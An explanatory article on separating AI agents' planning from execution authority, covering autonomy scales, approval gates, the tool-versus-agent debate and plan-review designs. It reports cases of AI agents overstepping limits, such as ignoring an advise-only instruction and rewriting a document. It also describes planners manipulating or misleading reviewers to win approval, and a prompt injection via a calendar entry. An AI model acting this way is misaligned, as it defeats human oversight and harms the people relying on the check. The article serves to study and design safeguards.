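# Separating planning from execution authority as a safety boundary for AI agents

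## Recommending, approving and acting: the basic distinctions

Separating planning from execution authority means letting an AI system propose what to do while a person, or another program, keeps the power to approve and carry out the proposal. Before language models existed, engineers divided work between people and machines along similar lines in remote-controlled submarines and airliner cockpits. Companies that sell AI agents now offer versions of this separation as a product feature. It also comes up in discussions of AI safety, because a system that can only propose seems to need less trust than one that can act.

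### Agents, plans and permission to act

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and takes a series of actions through software tools to complete a task, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as running in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. For example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip reads the vendor and amount from each photo and submits the expense. If the hotel bill exceeds the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the company's policy.

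Anthropic breaks an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (the files and systems the agent can reach). Most of the mechanisms that separate planning from execution are outside the model. For example, a model without access to expense software can still read a receipt but cannot file it.

Being an agent is a matter of degree. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides "agenticness" into four components: the complexity of the system's goals, the complexity of its environment, how well it adapts to surprises, and how far it can achieve its goals with little human intervention, which the paper calls independent execution. A required approval lowers independent execution but can leave the other three unchanged, so a system can be designed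 to plan very well without being able to act on its own.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a related distinction between autonomy and agency. It defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user, and treats this as a choice they can make whatever the agent's capability. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the tools available. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A developer can therefore restrain an agent in two different ways, by withholding tools or by requiring consent.

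A plan is a description of intended steps before anyone carries them out. Execution authority is the set of permissions and credentials that let a system change something outside itself without further consent. An approval gate is a point where nothing proceeds until a reviewer consents. The reviewer may be a person or an automated reviewer, which is a model or program that takes the person's place. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer stops.

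Gates also differ in how much they cover. A per-action prompt covers a single command or tool call, while whole-plan approval is one decision on a complete plan before work starts. Anthropic's products have both. Users can set a kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. In the programming agent Claude Code, Plan Mode lets the user review, edit and approve the entire plan before anything happens.

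Execution authority depends on who holds the credentials. An agent that holds a deletion key already has the authority to delete, even if it has instructions to ask first, because only its own behaviour prevents it from deleting without approval. If separate software keeps the key and releases it on approval, the agent has no such authority until then. Both setups can show the user the same approval button. Feng and colleagues point to a further weakness in letting the agent decide when to ask, because it may be hard for the agent to tell reliably which actions are consequential.

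### One job, three arrangements

Suppose a company's cloud storage account is nearly full, and an employee asks an agent to free some space. The agent lists the contents, sorts them by size and age, and proposes deleting all backups more than a year old. Most of these are redundant, but one is the only copy of a customer database that the company has to keep.

If the agent only advises, it has read-only access to the account. It writes the plan, perhaps down to the exact commands, and the employee carries it out. The employee keeps all the execution authority, and may notice the database's name halfway through or paste in the whole block of commands without reading it.

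If the agent acts after approval, it writes the same plan and the software shows it to a reviewer. If the reviewer approves, the agent runs the deletions. The reviewer can refuse, but has only a description to judge by. "Backups more than a year old" also describes the irreplaceable copy, so the reviewer may approve deleting it without realizing.

If the agent acts alone, it has permission to delete the database and does so. The employee learns of the deletion afterward, either from a log or when somebody needs the database.

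The plan and the mistake in it are identical each time. Shavit and colleagues give a different example, in which a user tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. They list several parties who could have prevented this. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer (the firm that builds the product around the model) could have blocked any action without explicit approval, the user could have withheld the power to make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Approval would probably have worked there, since almost anyone reading the request would have seen that it was absurd. The mistake in the backup plan is harder to catch because the plan looks sensible.

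Typing the commands may also differ in a meaningful way from only approving them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment on a simulated control task in which people performed better in normal operation when the machine carried out the actions. When the automation failed, however, people whom the design had excluded from carrying out the actions recovered less well. This result is only suggestive here, because a control task that unfolds minute by minute is quite different from a batch of deletions, but it is a reason not to dismiss typing the commands as mere drudgery.

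### Ten levels and four stages

The standard vocabulary for such arrangements comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Its ten-level scale runs from fully manual work to a machine that ignores its supervisor. The original table filled three pages, and later writers usually condense it. The version below applies the scale to the storage job. It paraphrases the list reprinted in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), a study of air traffic control.

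| Level | What the machine does | In the storage example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The employee searches the account and deletes by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every way to free space |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shortlists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends deleting old backups |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It deletes them after a yes |
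| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It will start in an hour unless someone objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It deletes them and sends a report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It deletes them and answers questions |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It reports only what it judges worth reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | It manages the storage as it sees fit |

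Advice alone is level 4, action after approval is level 5, and an agent that acts alone is somewhere from 7 upwards. Two of the steps between levels are larger than the even numbering suggests. Between levels 4 and 5, the machine gains the means to act. Between levels 5 and 6, the default changes, so that a deletion nobody has responded to goes ahead instead of being blocked. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and the scale is best read as a rough guide to design options.

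It also comes from a period when the person usually wrote the plan. In the late 1970s T. L. Brooks, then working on a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was building a control system for a robot arm. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator entered a string of commands: grasp the nut, turn it half a circle, pull, and if it resists, let go and repeat. The operator then saved the string and pressed a button to run it. With an AI agent, the machine writes the plan, and the person pressing the button has to understand steps they didn't write.

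Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale of ten levels with four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different level. In the storage job, these functions are listing the files, working out which are old, deciding to delete them, and deleting them. An agent that only advises performs the first three, though its choice is only a recommendation, and the employee deletes the files. This model describes the boundary more clearly than the ten levels do because it separates choosing an action from carrying it out.

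The phrase "human approval" tends to obscure which of the four functions the human performs. A reviewer who approves the deletions has a say in the choice, but may have had no part in gathering or analysing the information. If the reviewer knows about the backups only from the agent's listing, their check on the choice is only as reliable as that listing.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale is still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels of autonomy for programming work and relates each to a range on that scale.

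### Consent and exception

Aviation researchers distinguish levels 5 and 6 as management by consent, in which the machine acts only if a person agrees first, and management by exception, in which it acts unless a person objects.

In a survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, respondents strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference moved towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. This shift is reasonable for non-critical tasks but more worrying when pilots are busy, because a busy person is also less able to notice an exception.

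Management by exception began as advice to human managers. Dekker and Woods trace it back more than a century and quote Frederick Taylor's 1911 recommendation that a manager should see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the unusual items. From the 1970s, engineers gave the assistant's job to computers. Dekker and Woods argue that it is hard for a supervisor to time an intervention, because one who steps in early has little evidence to justify it, and one who waits may have to take over a situation that is already going wrong. A one-hour veto window on the storage job has a cruder version of this problem, because the employee's silence counts as approval even if they were at lunch for the whole hour.

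Many agent products combine management by consent with management by exception. Plan Mode asks for the user's consent to the plan. Its treatment of the individual actions that follow is much closer to management by exception, because the user can intervene at any point while the agent works.

### Where the approver stands

Feng and colleagues classify agents by the role left to the user, and list five roles in order of increasing agent autonomy. They illustrate all five with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

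- As an **operator**, the user does the long-term planning. The agent suggests search queries or completes code, and does not carry out its own suggestions until the user approves them.
- As a **collaborator**, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted, shares out the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- As a **consultant**, the user comments on the plan and the agent rewrites it. The user can pause the agent but may have no way to take control.
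- As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password, or when a consequential action needs a signature.
- As an **observer**, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

In this scheme, an approver consents to particular steps and, despite the name, does not sign off the whole plan. The agent shows the approver its plan for transparency but doesn't ask for comments, whereas collaborators and consultants do review whole plans. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles to rate the risk of companies' in-house agents, likewise describes the approver's consent as a green light in specified risk scenarios. In the storage example, an approver would have said beforehand that deletions need permission, and the agent would have requested it when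 it reached them.

The term "consultant" can be misread too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, also includes a competing scheme in which the roles describe the AI, so the consultant is the AI and the person consults it.

An agent that does all of the planning and none of the execution doesn't clearly fit any of the five roles. A user in the operator role does the planning, and a user in the collaborator role shares the execution with the agent. The scheme measures the user's involvement as a whole, so it can't easily represent this division of work.

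### Does the gate do any work?

Feng and colleagues argue that an observer-level agent that can earn money on its own and an approver-level agent that needs only one simple approval to do so pose similar risks. A safety test might still rate the observer-level agent as more dangerous because only it can earn money without approval.

One open question is whether separating planning from execution changes how well aligned an AI system must be, meaning how closely its aims must match what the people it serves want. A planner without execution authority might safely have worse aims than a system that acts, a claim central to the long argument over AI "tools" and "agents". But if people reliably follow the planner's plans, its aims may need to be just as good.

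The other question is whether the reviewer actually reviews. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as approval requests accumulate. Anthropic cites a mild form of it as a reason for Plan Mode, noting that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Even professionals may consent without understanding what they approve. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), airline pilots were often unable to detect conflicts in what the automation proposed. Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent could take advantage of a disengaged user to get risky actions approved.

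An approval gate can make up for an agent's poor alignment only to the extent that the reviewer catches bad plans. If the reviewer catches none of them, requiring approval only delays the agent's actions.

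## Whether an AI that acts needs better alignment than one that advises

The best-known case for trusting an AI adviser further than an AI agent comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute, a charity, expected machines far more intelligent than humans and wanted to work out in advance what goal to give them. Karnofsky (2012) thought this was extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the goal and found no fault, he thought that switching the machine on would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He thought it would be safer to build a machine that never acted on its own conclusions.

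Karnofsky called such a machine a tool and defined it by two instructions. The first is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The second is to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well. An agent has the same first instruction, but its second is to execute A. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

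This argument makes two separate claims. The first is that a person sees the plan before anything happens. The second is that a tool has no motive to mislead that person, because neither instruction tells it to make P large in the real world. The tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. Withholding execution authority gives a person the chance to read the plan, but it doesn't remove a motive to mislead, because a model that has learned to pursue goals still has them after an administrator takes away its credentials.

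For an AI agent behind an approval gate, the argument then goes like this:

1. A bad proposal harms nobody until someone acts on it.
2. A person stands between the proposal and the action.
3. That person can recognise a bad plan.
4. An adviser can therefore safely be less well aligned than an agent.

How much less alignment an adviser needs depends on how many of its harmful plans the reviewer catches. If the reviewer stops nine in ten, an adviser could propose ten times as many harmful plans as an agent acting alone, and the same number would get through. That margin is useful, but it is a difference of degree. It would be a difference in kind only if the reviewer caught practically every harmful plan, or if the adviser lacked whatever makes a misaligned agent dangerous.

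### Harm before anyone acts

Some outputs have effects simply because people read them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an election forecast, which can change the election even if the system that made it only predicts. A list of old backups doesn't have this kind of effect, so for most office work it is roughly true that a proposal does no harm unless someone acts on it. This is less true when the advice concerns the reader's own choices about the AI, such as whether to keep using it.

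Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute who published a reply to Karnofsky in 2012, has a more sweeping objection. In a 2021 debate held over a chat server, he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered a system that makes far better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked why this would be safer. If a superintelligence designs microscopic machines in the form of DNA sequences, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email.

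Yudkowsky also used an imaginary time machine to argue that a system can be dangerous without a scheming mind. The machine emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to the most paperclips. It has no thoughts or desires, but if killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them. On this view, a plan is dangerous because of the strength of the search that found it, regardless of who carries it out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes the same point about both agents and "oracles" that only output plans. In its dialogue, one speaker says that people wrongly locate the problem in the AI that decides and acts, when it is in "the actual raw difficulty of the search".

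The DNA example is persuasive partly because the person in it retypes a sequence without understanding it, which only slows the process down. A person who understood the plan could refuse to pass it on, so the choice of who carries it out would matter a great deal. The example is therefore evidence against relying on reviewers who can't judge the plan, but it doesn't show how many plans are that hard to judge.

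The dangerous-plan argument also assumes that valuable plans require a powerful and general search. Ngo pointed out that AI systems already beat humans at several tasks without searching generally enough to even attempt to take over the world, and Yudkowsky agreed. A chess program, for example, finds moves that no grandmaster would, but it searches only through chess moves. They disagreed about how far this could go. Yudkowsky compared hoping for a brilliant but narrow planner to hoping for a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Someone could build one in principle, but training is likely to produce the general skill first.

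Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, made a related point to Karnofsky in late 2022. According to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky's account of their exchange, Soares thinks that training an AI to do major scientific research would by default be dangerous in itself. If so, the danger begins before anyone has decided whether to let the finished system act, and before a gate around its outputs takes effect.

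Ngo's most effective reply was to imagine a planner for hypothetical situations. Given an invented starting point and a goal, it writes a plan for getting from one to the other, without trying to change its actual surroundings. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent design and that it might be noticeably less dangerous "on the margins". He objected that training might not produce it, that some plans that would kill the operators in an imaginary case might kill the real ones too, and that anyone could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical situation. Soares then pointed out that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the difference was only "one line of outer shell command", meaning a single typed instruction telling the computer to run the plan.

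One reader of the transcript complained that any loaded gun is a trigger pull away from killing somebody, which is a reason for care but doesn't explain how the gun would go off. As this reader pictured separation, an operator asks for a plan to make paperclips, sees that the first step is to manipulate the operator, stops reading, and never executes the plan. Another reader answered that a competent planner would have foreseen this, so either the manipulation works on someone who reads it, or the planner predicts that it will fail and writes a different plan.

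The outcome of that exchange depends on what the planner's score measures. A plan can score highly because it would work if somebody carried it out, or because showing it to people would bring about the desired result. Manipulating the reader helps a planner only if its score counts the effects of showing the plan. Karnofsky's tool ignores those effects and only reports which action scored highest. The sceptical reader doubted that a real system would stay that way, because people correct a system that produces plans they dislike, and with enough correction it will favour whatever they accept. The safety of an unexecuted plan therefore depends on how developers trained the planner as well as on what they allow it to do.

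### Whether the person stays in between

Karnofsky noted that in nearly all modern software a programmer can separate calculating an action from executing it, and took this as evidence that very capable AI could run as a tool. But this also makes a tool easy to convert into an agent, because a programmer who can replace "execute" with "summarise" can also change it back.

*Tool AI* is also less typical of software than Karnofsky suggested. A car's stability control brakes individual wheels without the driver's approval, and a computer moves data around its memory without the user's. Engineers require human approval where they think it is worth the delay, and they often decide it isn't.

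In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen turns this into a general prediction. Part of the argument is economic and uses Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person, and this may hold even if the new system is worse in other respects.

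Chess shows how this can happen in stages. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the program proposed moves and the humans, who no longer had to be grandmasters, chose among them. By around 2007, on Gwern's account, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help by preparing openings. In that setting, the person choosing the moves had become a source of mistakes instead of a safeguard. But chess is unusually well suited to removing people, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

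Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to think about a problem learns more efficiently than one that takes whatever it is given. An agent can also imitate a tool by only communicating, so with enough training the best agent should at least match the best tool. This argument is about what is achievable, so it is weak evidence about any particular pair of systems. It does imply that people who keep their AI as a tool may get worse advice as well as slower execution.

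Events since then have largely supported Gwern's argument, at least commercially. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible" and that AI systems' agentic abilities have grown exponentially. Karnofsky had anticipated a version of the objection, in which developers choose agents to gain power before their rivals do. He replied that developers in that much of a hurry would also ignore theories of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

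I think this reply is right, though limited. Gwern's argument shows that a gate's owner has reasons to remove it, not that the gate fails while it is in place. Legal requirements and fear of rare but very large losses can slow its removal, as Gwern acknowledges, so the gate is likely to last longest where approval is compulsory or a single mistake would be ruinous. Elsewhere, owners may remove it gradually and for sensible reasons. Karnofsky described how this could happen. Once particular steps of human review had proved to work as intended, developers could let the system skip them when it collected data.

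### What a reviewer can see

The definition of a tool requires it to summarise its calculation "in a user-friendly manner". Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI safety, argued in *Tools versus agents* that this summary is nearly the whole problem. The best plan for a hard task will probably be a long series of instructions to run this algorithm, fund that laboratory and email this politician, or simply a sequence of commands to type. It will rarely be a sentence that anybody could assess, so the user has to rely on the system to explain what the plan would do.

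The system then needs some standard for a good summary, and that standard can go wrong just as an agent's goal can. If the standard is that people in the future would agree the summary was good, a plan to alter everyone's mind so that they agree would meet it perfectly. People can't solve this by comparing several summaries and picking the best, because they don't know what plan the summaries describe. They can practise on toy problems and make spot checks, but Armstrong considered this only better than nothing, and hardly enough for plans that affect the whole future of humanity.

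Much smaller cases have the same weakness, such as the accurate but incomplete description of the old backups. Even an honest explanation can be useless if it is too long. For example, the full reason for a chess program's move may be a tree of billions of positions.

Karnofsky expected tools to show their reasoning transparently, and where they do, a reviewer need not depend on the tool's summary. Reviewers can also learn from bad proposals. Armstrong imagined asking a tool to prevent human suffering and getting back a long list of ways to kill everyone. The programmers would learn from the list that the system had misunderstood them and could correct it before anyone was hurt, whereas an agent with the same misunderstanding would have acted on it.

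People who carry out a plan by hand have more chances to notice a problem. In Armstrong's example, a plan consists of killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on through the population. Even if the wording disguised this, the people following it would become suspicious after the first couple of deaths and stop. But Armstrong also noted that a system that takes people's reactions into account will score such a plan poorly, because a plan abandoned halfway doesn't achieve its goal. The system will instead favor plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late, so requiring human cooperation would filter out crude bad plans but not seductive ones.

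Armstrong concluded that a tool would be slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much". That conclusion is about superintelligent systems whose scores depend partly on how people respond. If a system has ordinary ability, or its scores ignore its audience, the reviewer should improve safety by more than that. How much more is an empirical question that the thought experiment about Abdul and Beatrice can't answer.

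### An adviser without goals

Karnofsky assumed that a tool would have no wants. Bengio has spent several years on a design meant to make this true, called Scientist AI, and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. Bengio and colleagues describe a system with two parts. A world model proposes explanations for the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. It keeps no memory between questions.

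Bengio and colleagues' analysis of agency is useful even to someone who doubts the design. They divide agency into affordances (the range of actions open to the system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and treat each as a matter of degree. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has no affordances, however intelligent they are. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three properties to cause a catastrophic loss of control, so that eliminating any one would prevent most such risks.

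An approval gate only limits a system's affordances, and it can't reduce them to zero while people read the output. The paper notes that even a system on an isolated computer can affect the world through its operators. For this reason, the Scientist AI design also aims to remove goal-directedness. Developers would fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on the effects of the system's answers. At the optimum of that objective, each question has exactly one correct probability, so a system that reached it couldn't choose a more convenient answer. Users could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, which would address the problem with the election forecast.

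By this standard, the models companies now sell as planners are not goalless tools. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to predict human text lacks goals, but that it typically acquires them in later training, when developers reward it for following instructions and pleasing people. Without execution authority, such a model still has goals, intelligence, and people who read its output.

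Later work has tried to strengthen the case for the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by researchers at LawZero and several universities, argues formally that a predictor trained this way can honestly predict agents and the consequences of their actions without being an agent itself. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This is reassuring if training picks more or less evenly from that space. In his remark about red and blue cars, Yudkowsky in effect doubts that it does, since training can still tend to find systems that are rare among all possible ones.

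LawZero describes the formal argument as resting on assumptions and addressing only one risk, that the predictor develops hidden goals of its own. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. The last exclusion matters because a user can easily turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding in what happens next. Bengio and colleagues say that technical safeguards won't be enough to prevent this without laws and other forms of social coordination.

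If the design works, a goalless adviser such as a Scientist AI might differ in kind from an AI that acts, because it would have no motive to deceive. In the storage job, it could estimate the probability that deleting a given file would destroy the only copy of something important, which is what a reviewer needs to know, but somebody else would still have to draft the plan. Bengio and colleagues propose using it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026), which gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch, adds that such a predictor should work alongside independent verification and operational controls. The most promising use of a Scientist AI may therefore be to judge other systems' plans before they are carried out.

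### What the power to act adds

Suppose a model writes the same plans whether or not it holds the credentials to execute them. Giving it the credentials changes four things, three of which are matters of degree.

**Speed and volume** are the most obvious differences between an AI that acts and one that advises. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each request gets through 96 in an eight-hour day, while an agent that acts once a second takes 28,800 actions. But if the reviewer approves whole plans of 300 actions each, those 96 approvals also release 28,800 actions. Execution authority lets more happen before a person notices, but a generous approval policy can allow just as much. Speed still matters for recovery. In fast trading, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, losses can mount before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

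**Irreversible steps** come from the plan more than from whoever carries it out. A deleted database is gone whether an agent or an employee typed the command. A gate provides a pause beforehand, and an employee who runs the commands by hand has further pauses between them, as Armstrong's would-be killers did. Whole-plan approval keeps the first pause but removes most of the others. This too is a difference of degree, but a pause matters far more before an irreversible act than before one that someone can undo, because a single irreversible act can do all the harm.

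Karnofsky's tool works from a fixed set of data, while an agent gets feedback from the world after each step and adjusts. Feedback can make an agent safer. An agent that opens a backup and finds the company's customer list can stop, whereas a plan written in advance may rest on a wrong guess about what the backup contains. Feedback also makes the agent more capable and more aware of its own situation, and its later actions can differ from anything the reviewer saw. An adviser gets the same information more slowly when people paste results back into a chat and ask what to do next. Ngo likewise treated causal impact on the world as a matter of degree. Yudkowsky answered that the amount matters less than the abilities a system needs to have any impact at all. His example was that people in the sixteenth century would have found one mRNA vaccine about as hard to make as a hundred million. Feedback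 clearly varies by degree, but whether the resulting danger does too is still disputed.

**The loss of an independent check** is the one change that could amount to a difference in kind, because either something outside the planner has to agree before the action happens or nothing does. When an agent holds the credentials, a single failure is enough to cause harm. With a gate, the planner has to propose something harmful and the reviewer has to approve it. Whether losing the check is a difference in kind in practice depends on how those two failures are related. If one plan in a hundred is harmful and the reviewer misses one harmful plan in ten, regardless of how the planner went wrong, one plan in a thousand is harmful and gets through. If the reviewer misses exactly the problems that the planner overlooks or conceals, the figure is still one in a hundred.

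### The reviewer the argument needs

The case for accepting weaker alignment in an AI that only advises depends on having a reviewer who is independent of the planner and able to judge its plans. A separate person with the power to approve plans is not independent if the planner's own summary is their only source of information. The check is also weaker if the planner has learned what the reviewer tends to approve. An automated reviewer may make the same mistakes as the planner if developers built both from the same model.

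The reviewer's ability to judge plans is the harder requirement, because it gets harder to meet as the planner improves. Bengio and colleagues say that an AI guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards. A human reviewer can sometimes be less capable than the planner, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. But a person reviewing a novel DNA sequence may have to rely only on trust in the planner, which then needs to be about as well aligned as one that acts. Even experts who are competent to question an agent's recommendation may defer to it.

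The storage job can meet both requirements. The reviewer would check the files marked for deletion against the company's own list of records it has to keep, find the customer database on that list, and refuse the deletion, whatever the agent had called the file.

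## How plan-review systems work, and how actions depart from approved plans

Refusing to let an agent delete the customer database protects it only if the agent has no other way to delete it. When a reviewer approves a plan, they approve a description, and the software may then do something that doesn't match it. How well either decision protects the system depends on who holds the credentials, what the approval gate records, and what happens when a step doesn't go as planned.

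### From the plan to the action

Plan-review systems vary in detail, but most follow a sequence like this one:

```
plan = planner.write(task, read_only_view)
decision = gate.ask(reviewer, plan)
if decision is not "approve":
    stop, or return the plan to the planner with comments

for step in plan:
    if step no longer matches what the reviewer approved:
        return to the planner, then to the gate
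    result = executor.run(step, credentials)
    log(step, result)
```

In the storage job, the planner is a model that can list files but can't change them. It writes a plan, and the gate shows the plan to the reviewer and records the reviewer's decision. The executor is a separate program that holds the deletion key and carries out the steps. If a file is missing or the storage service returns an error, the executor stops and the planner writes a new plan, which must also go through the gate.

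The executor can be simple software that runs fixed commands, or it can be another AI agent. Simple software does only what the plan spells out. An agent can carry out a vague plan, but to do so it makes decisions that the reviewer never saw.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes one way to build the gate. When a workflow reaches a step that needs approval, it issues a token and pauses. An approval app shows the request to a reviewer, then returns the token marked as a success or failure. The app, not the agent, holds the credentials that restart the workflow. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. Under the one-hour veto window described earlier, by contrast, the action goes ahead if nobody responds.

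### Instructions and credentials

A developer can keep a planner from acting by telling it not to or by withholding the tools it would need to act. Microsoft's *Separate planning, reasoning, and execution*, a training unit for teams that use agents on GitHub, treats an instruction not to edit files as guidance and only tool limits as enforcement. It recommends giving the planning agent read-only tools and handing the approved plan to a separate agent that can make changes.

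A model reads an instruction alongside the task, the files it opens and its own earlier reasoning, and any of these may influence it more than the instruction does. A credential check runs in separate software, which refuses any request without the right key, regardless of what the model has read or concluded.

Coding agents do not reliably follow written instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared developers' standing instructions for their agents with the code changes the agents then made, across 268 software projects. Average compliance with the 2,053 instructions that the study could check was 59.8%. Agents either always followed or never followed most of these instructions, so a developer who sees one instruction obeyed learns little about whether agents will follow another.

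Users of AI agents have had the same problem when they tell an agent only to advise. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a complaint from someone who wanted an agent to give recommendations and found that it had started rewriting the document. Without write access, the agent could still have ignored the instruction, but it could not have changed the document.

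A product's planning mode can still allow some execution. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's plan mode lets the agent read files and run commands approved by an automated reviewer, where one is available. However, users can write rules that deny particular tools, and the program around the model applies these rules in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks.

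The protection that credentials provide also depends on their scope. A key that can delete any file in the account lets the executor delete the customer database, even if the reviewer meant the key only for old backups. A key limited to one folder would protect everything outside it, however badly the planner, reviewer and executor misunderstood each other.

### What the reviewer decides on

In whole-plan approval, the reviewer sees how the steps fit together and can reject the whole approach before the agent has done any work. Microsoft's version uses pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a shared body of code. In a plan-first pull request, the agent submits only a plan, people discuss and approve it, and then the agent writes the code. In the combined version, the agent submits the plan together with the first code changes. Microsoft recommends the plan-first version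 for work that is risky or hard to reverse, and the combined version when speed matters more and mistakes do little harm.

In both versions, a person must also approve the finished code before it is merged. This check is stronger than plan approval in one respect, because the reviewer can inspect the actual change. Software teams can work this way because code on a separate branch affects nobody until someone merges it. Live storage has no such branch, though moving files to a trash folder before permanently deleting them comes close.

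With per-action prompts, what happens is much less likely to differ from what the reviewer approved. In Claude Code's manual mode, the program asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. But the reviewer sees one step at a time, with little sense of where the steps are leading, and a storage job with 300 deletions could produce 300 requests. AWS warns that people start to rubber-stamp requests when every action is sent to them. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions now start by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

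Requiring approval only for risky actions reduces the number of requests, but makes safety depend on how the system sorts actions by risk. AWS's baseline is to let agents read freely, require one reviewer for low-risk changes, and apply stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It advises sorting actions with fixed rules, because a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent might be manipulated into marking a dangerous request as safe. However, fixed rules classify actions by type, so they treat deleting a redundant backup the same as deleting an only copy.

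In joint planning, the person helps write the plan as well as approving it. Magentic-UI, a research prototype for web tasks that Microsoft released in 2025, lets the user and the agent edit a plan together before the agent starts. An employee who knows about the customer database can add a step to protect it, which is more useful than approving or rejecting a plan that doesn't mention it. For vague or consequential tasks, Mittal and colleagues suggest adding a dry run that previews the whole workflow and lets the user correct it. Joint planning takes more of the user's time than any other arrangement here, so it suits a few important jobs better than a constant stream of small ones.

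### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted

Some designs separate planning from execution mainly to protect the agent from prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An agent that chooses each step after reading the results of the last one is exposed to this attack every time it reads.

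*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two actions, reading the calendar and emailing him. Hidden instructions in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but they can still change what the email says, because its text comes from the calendar. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) sums up the pattern as planning in a trusted state and then holding the plan fixed.

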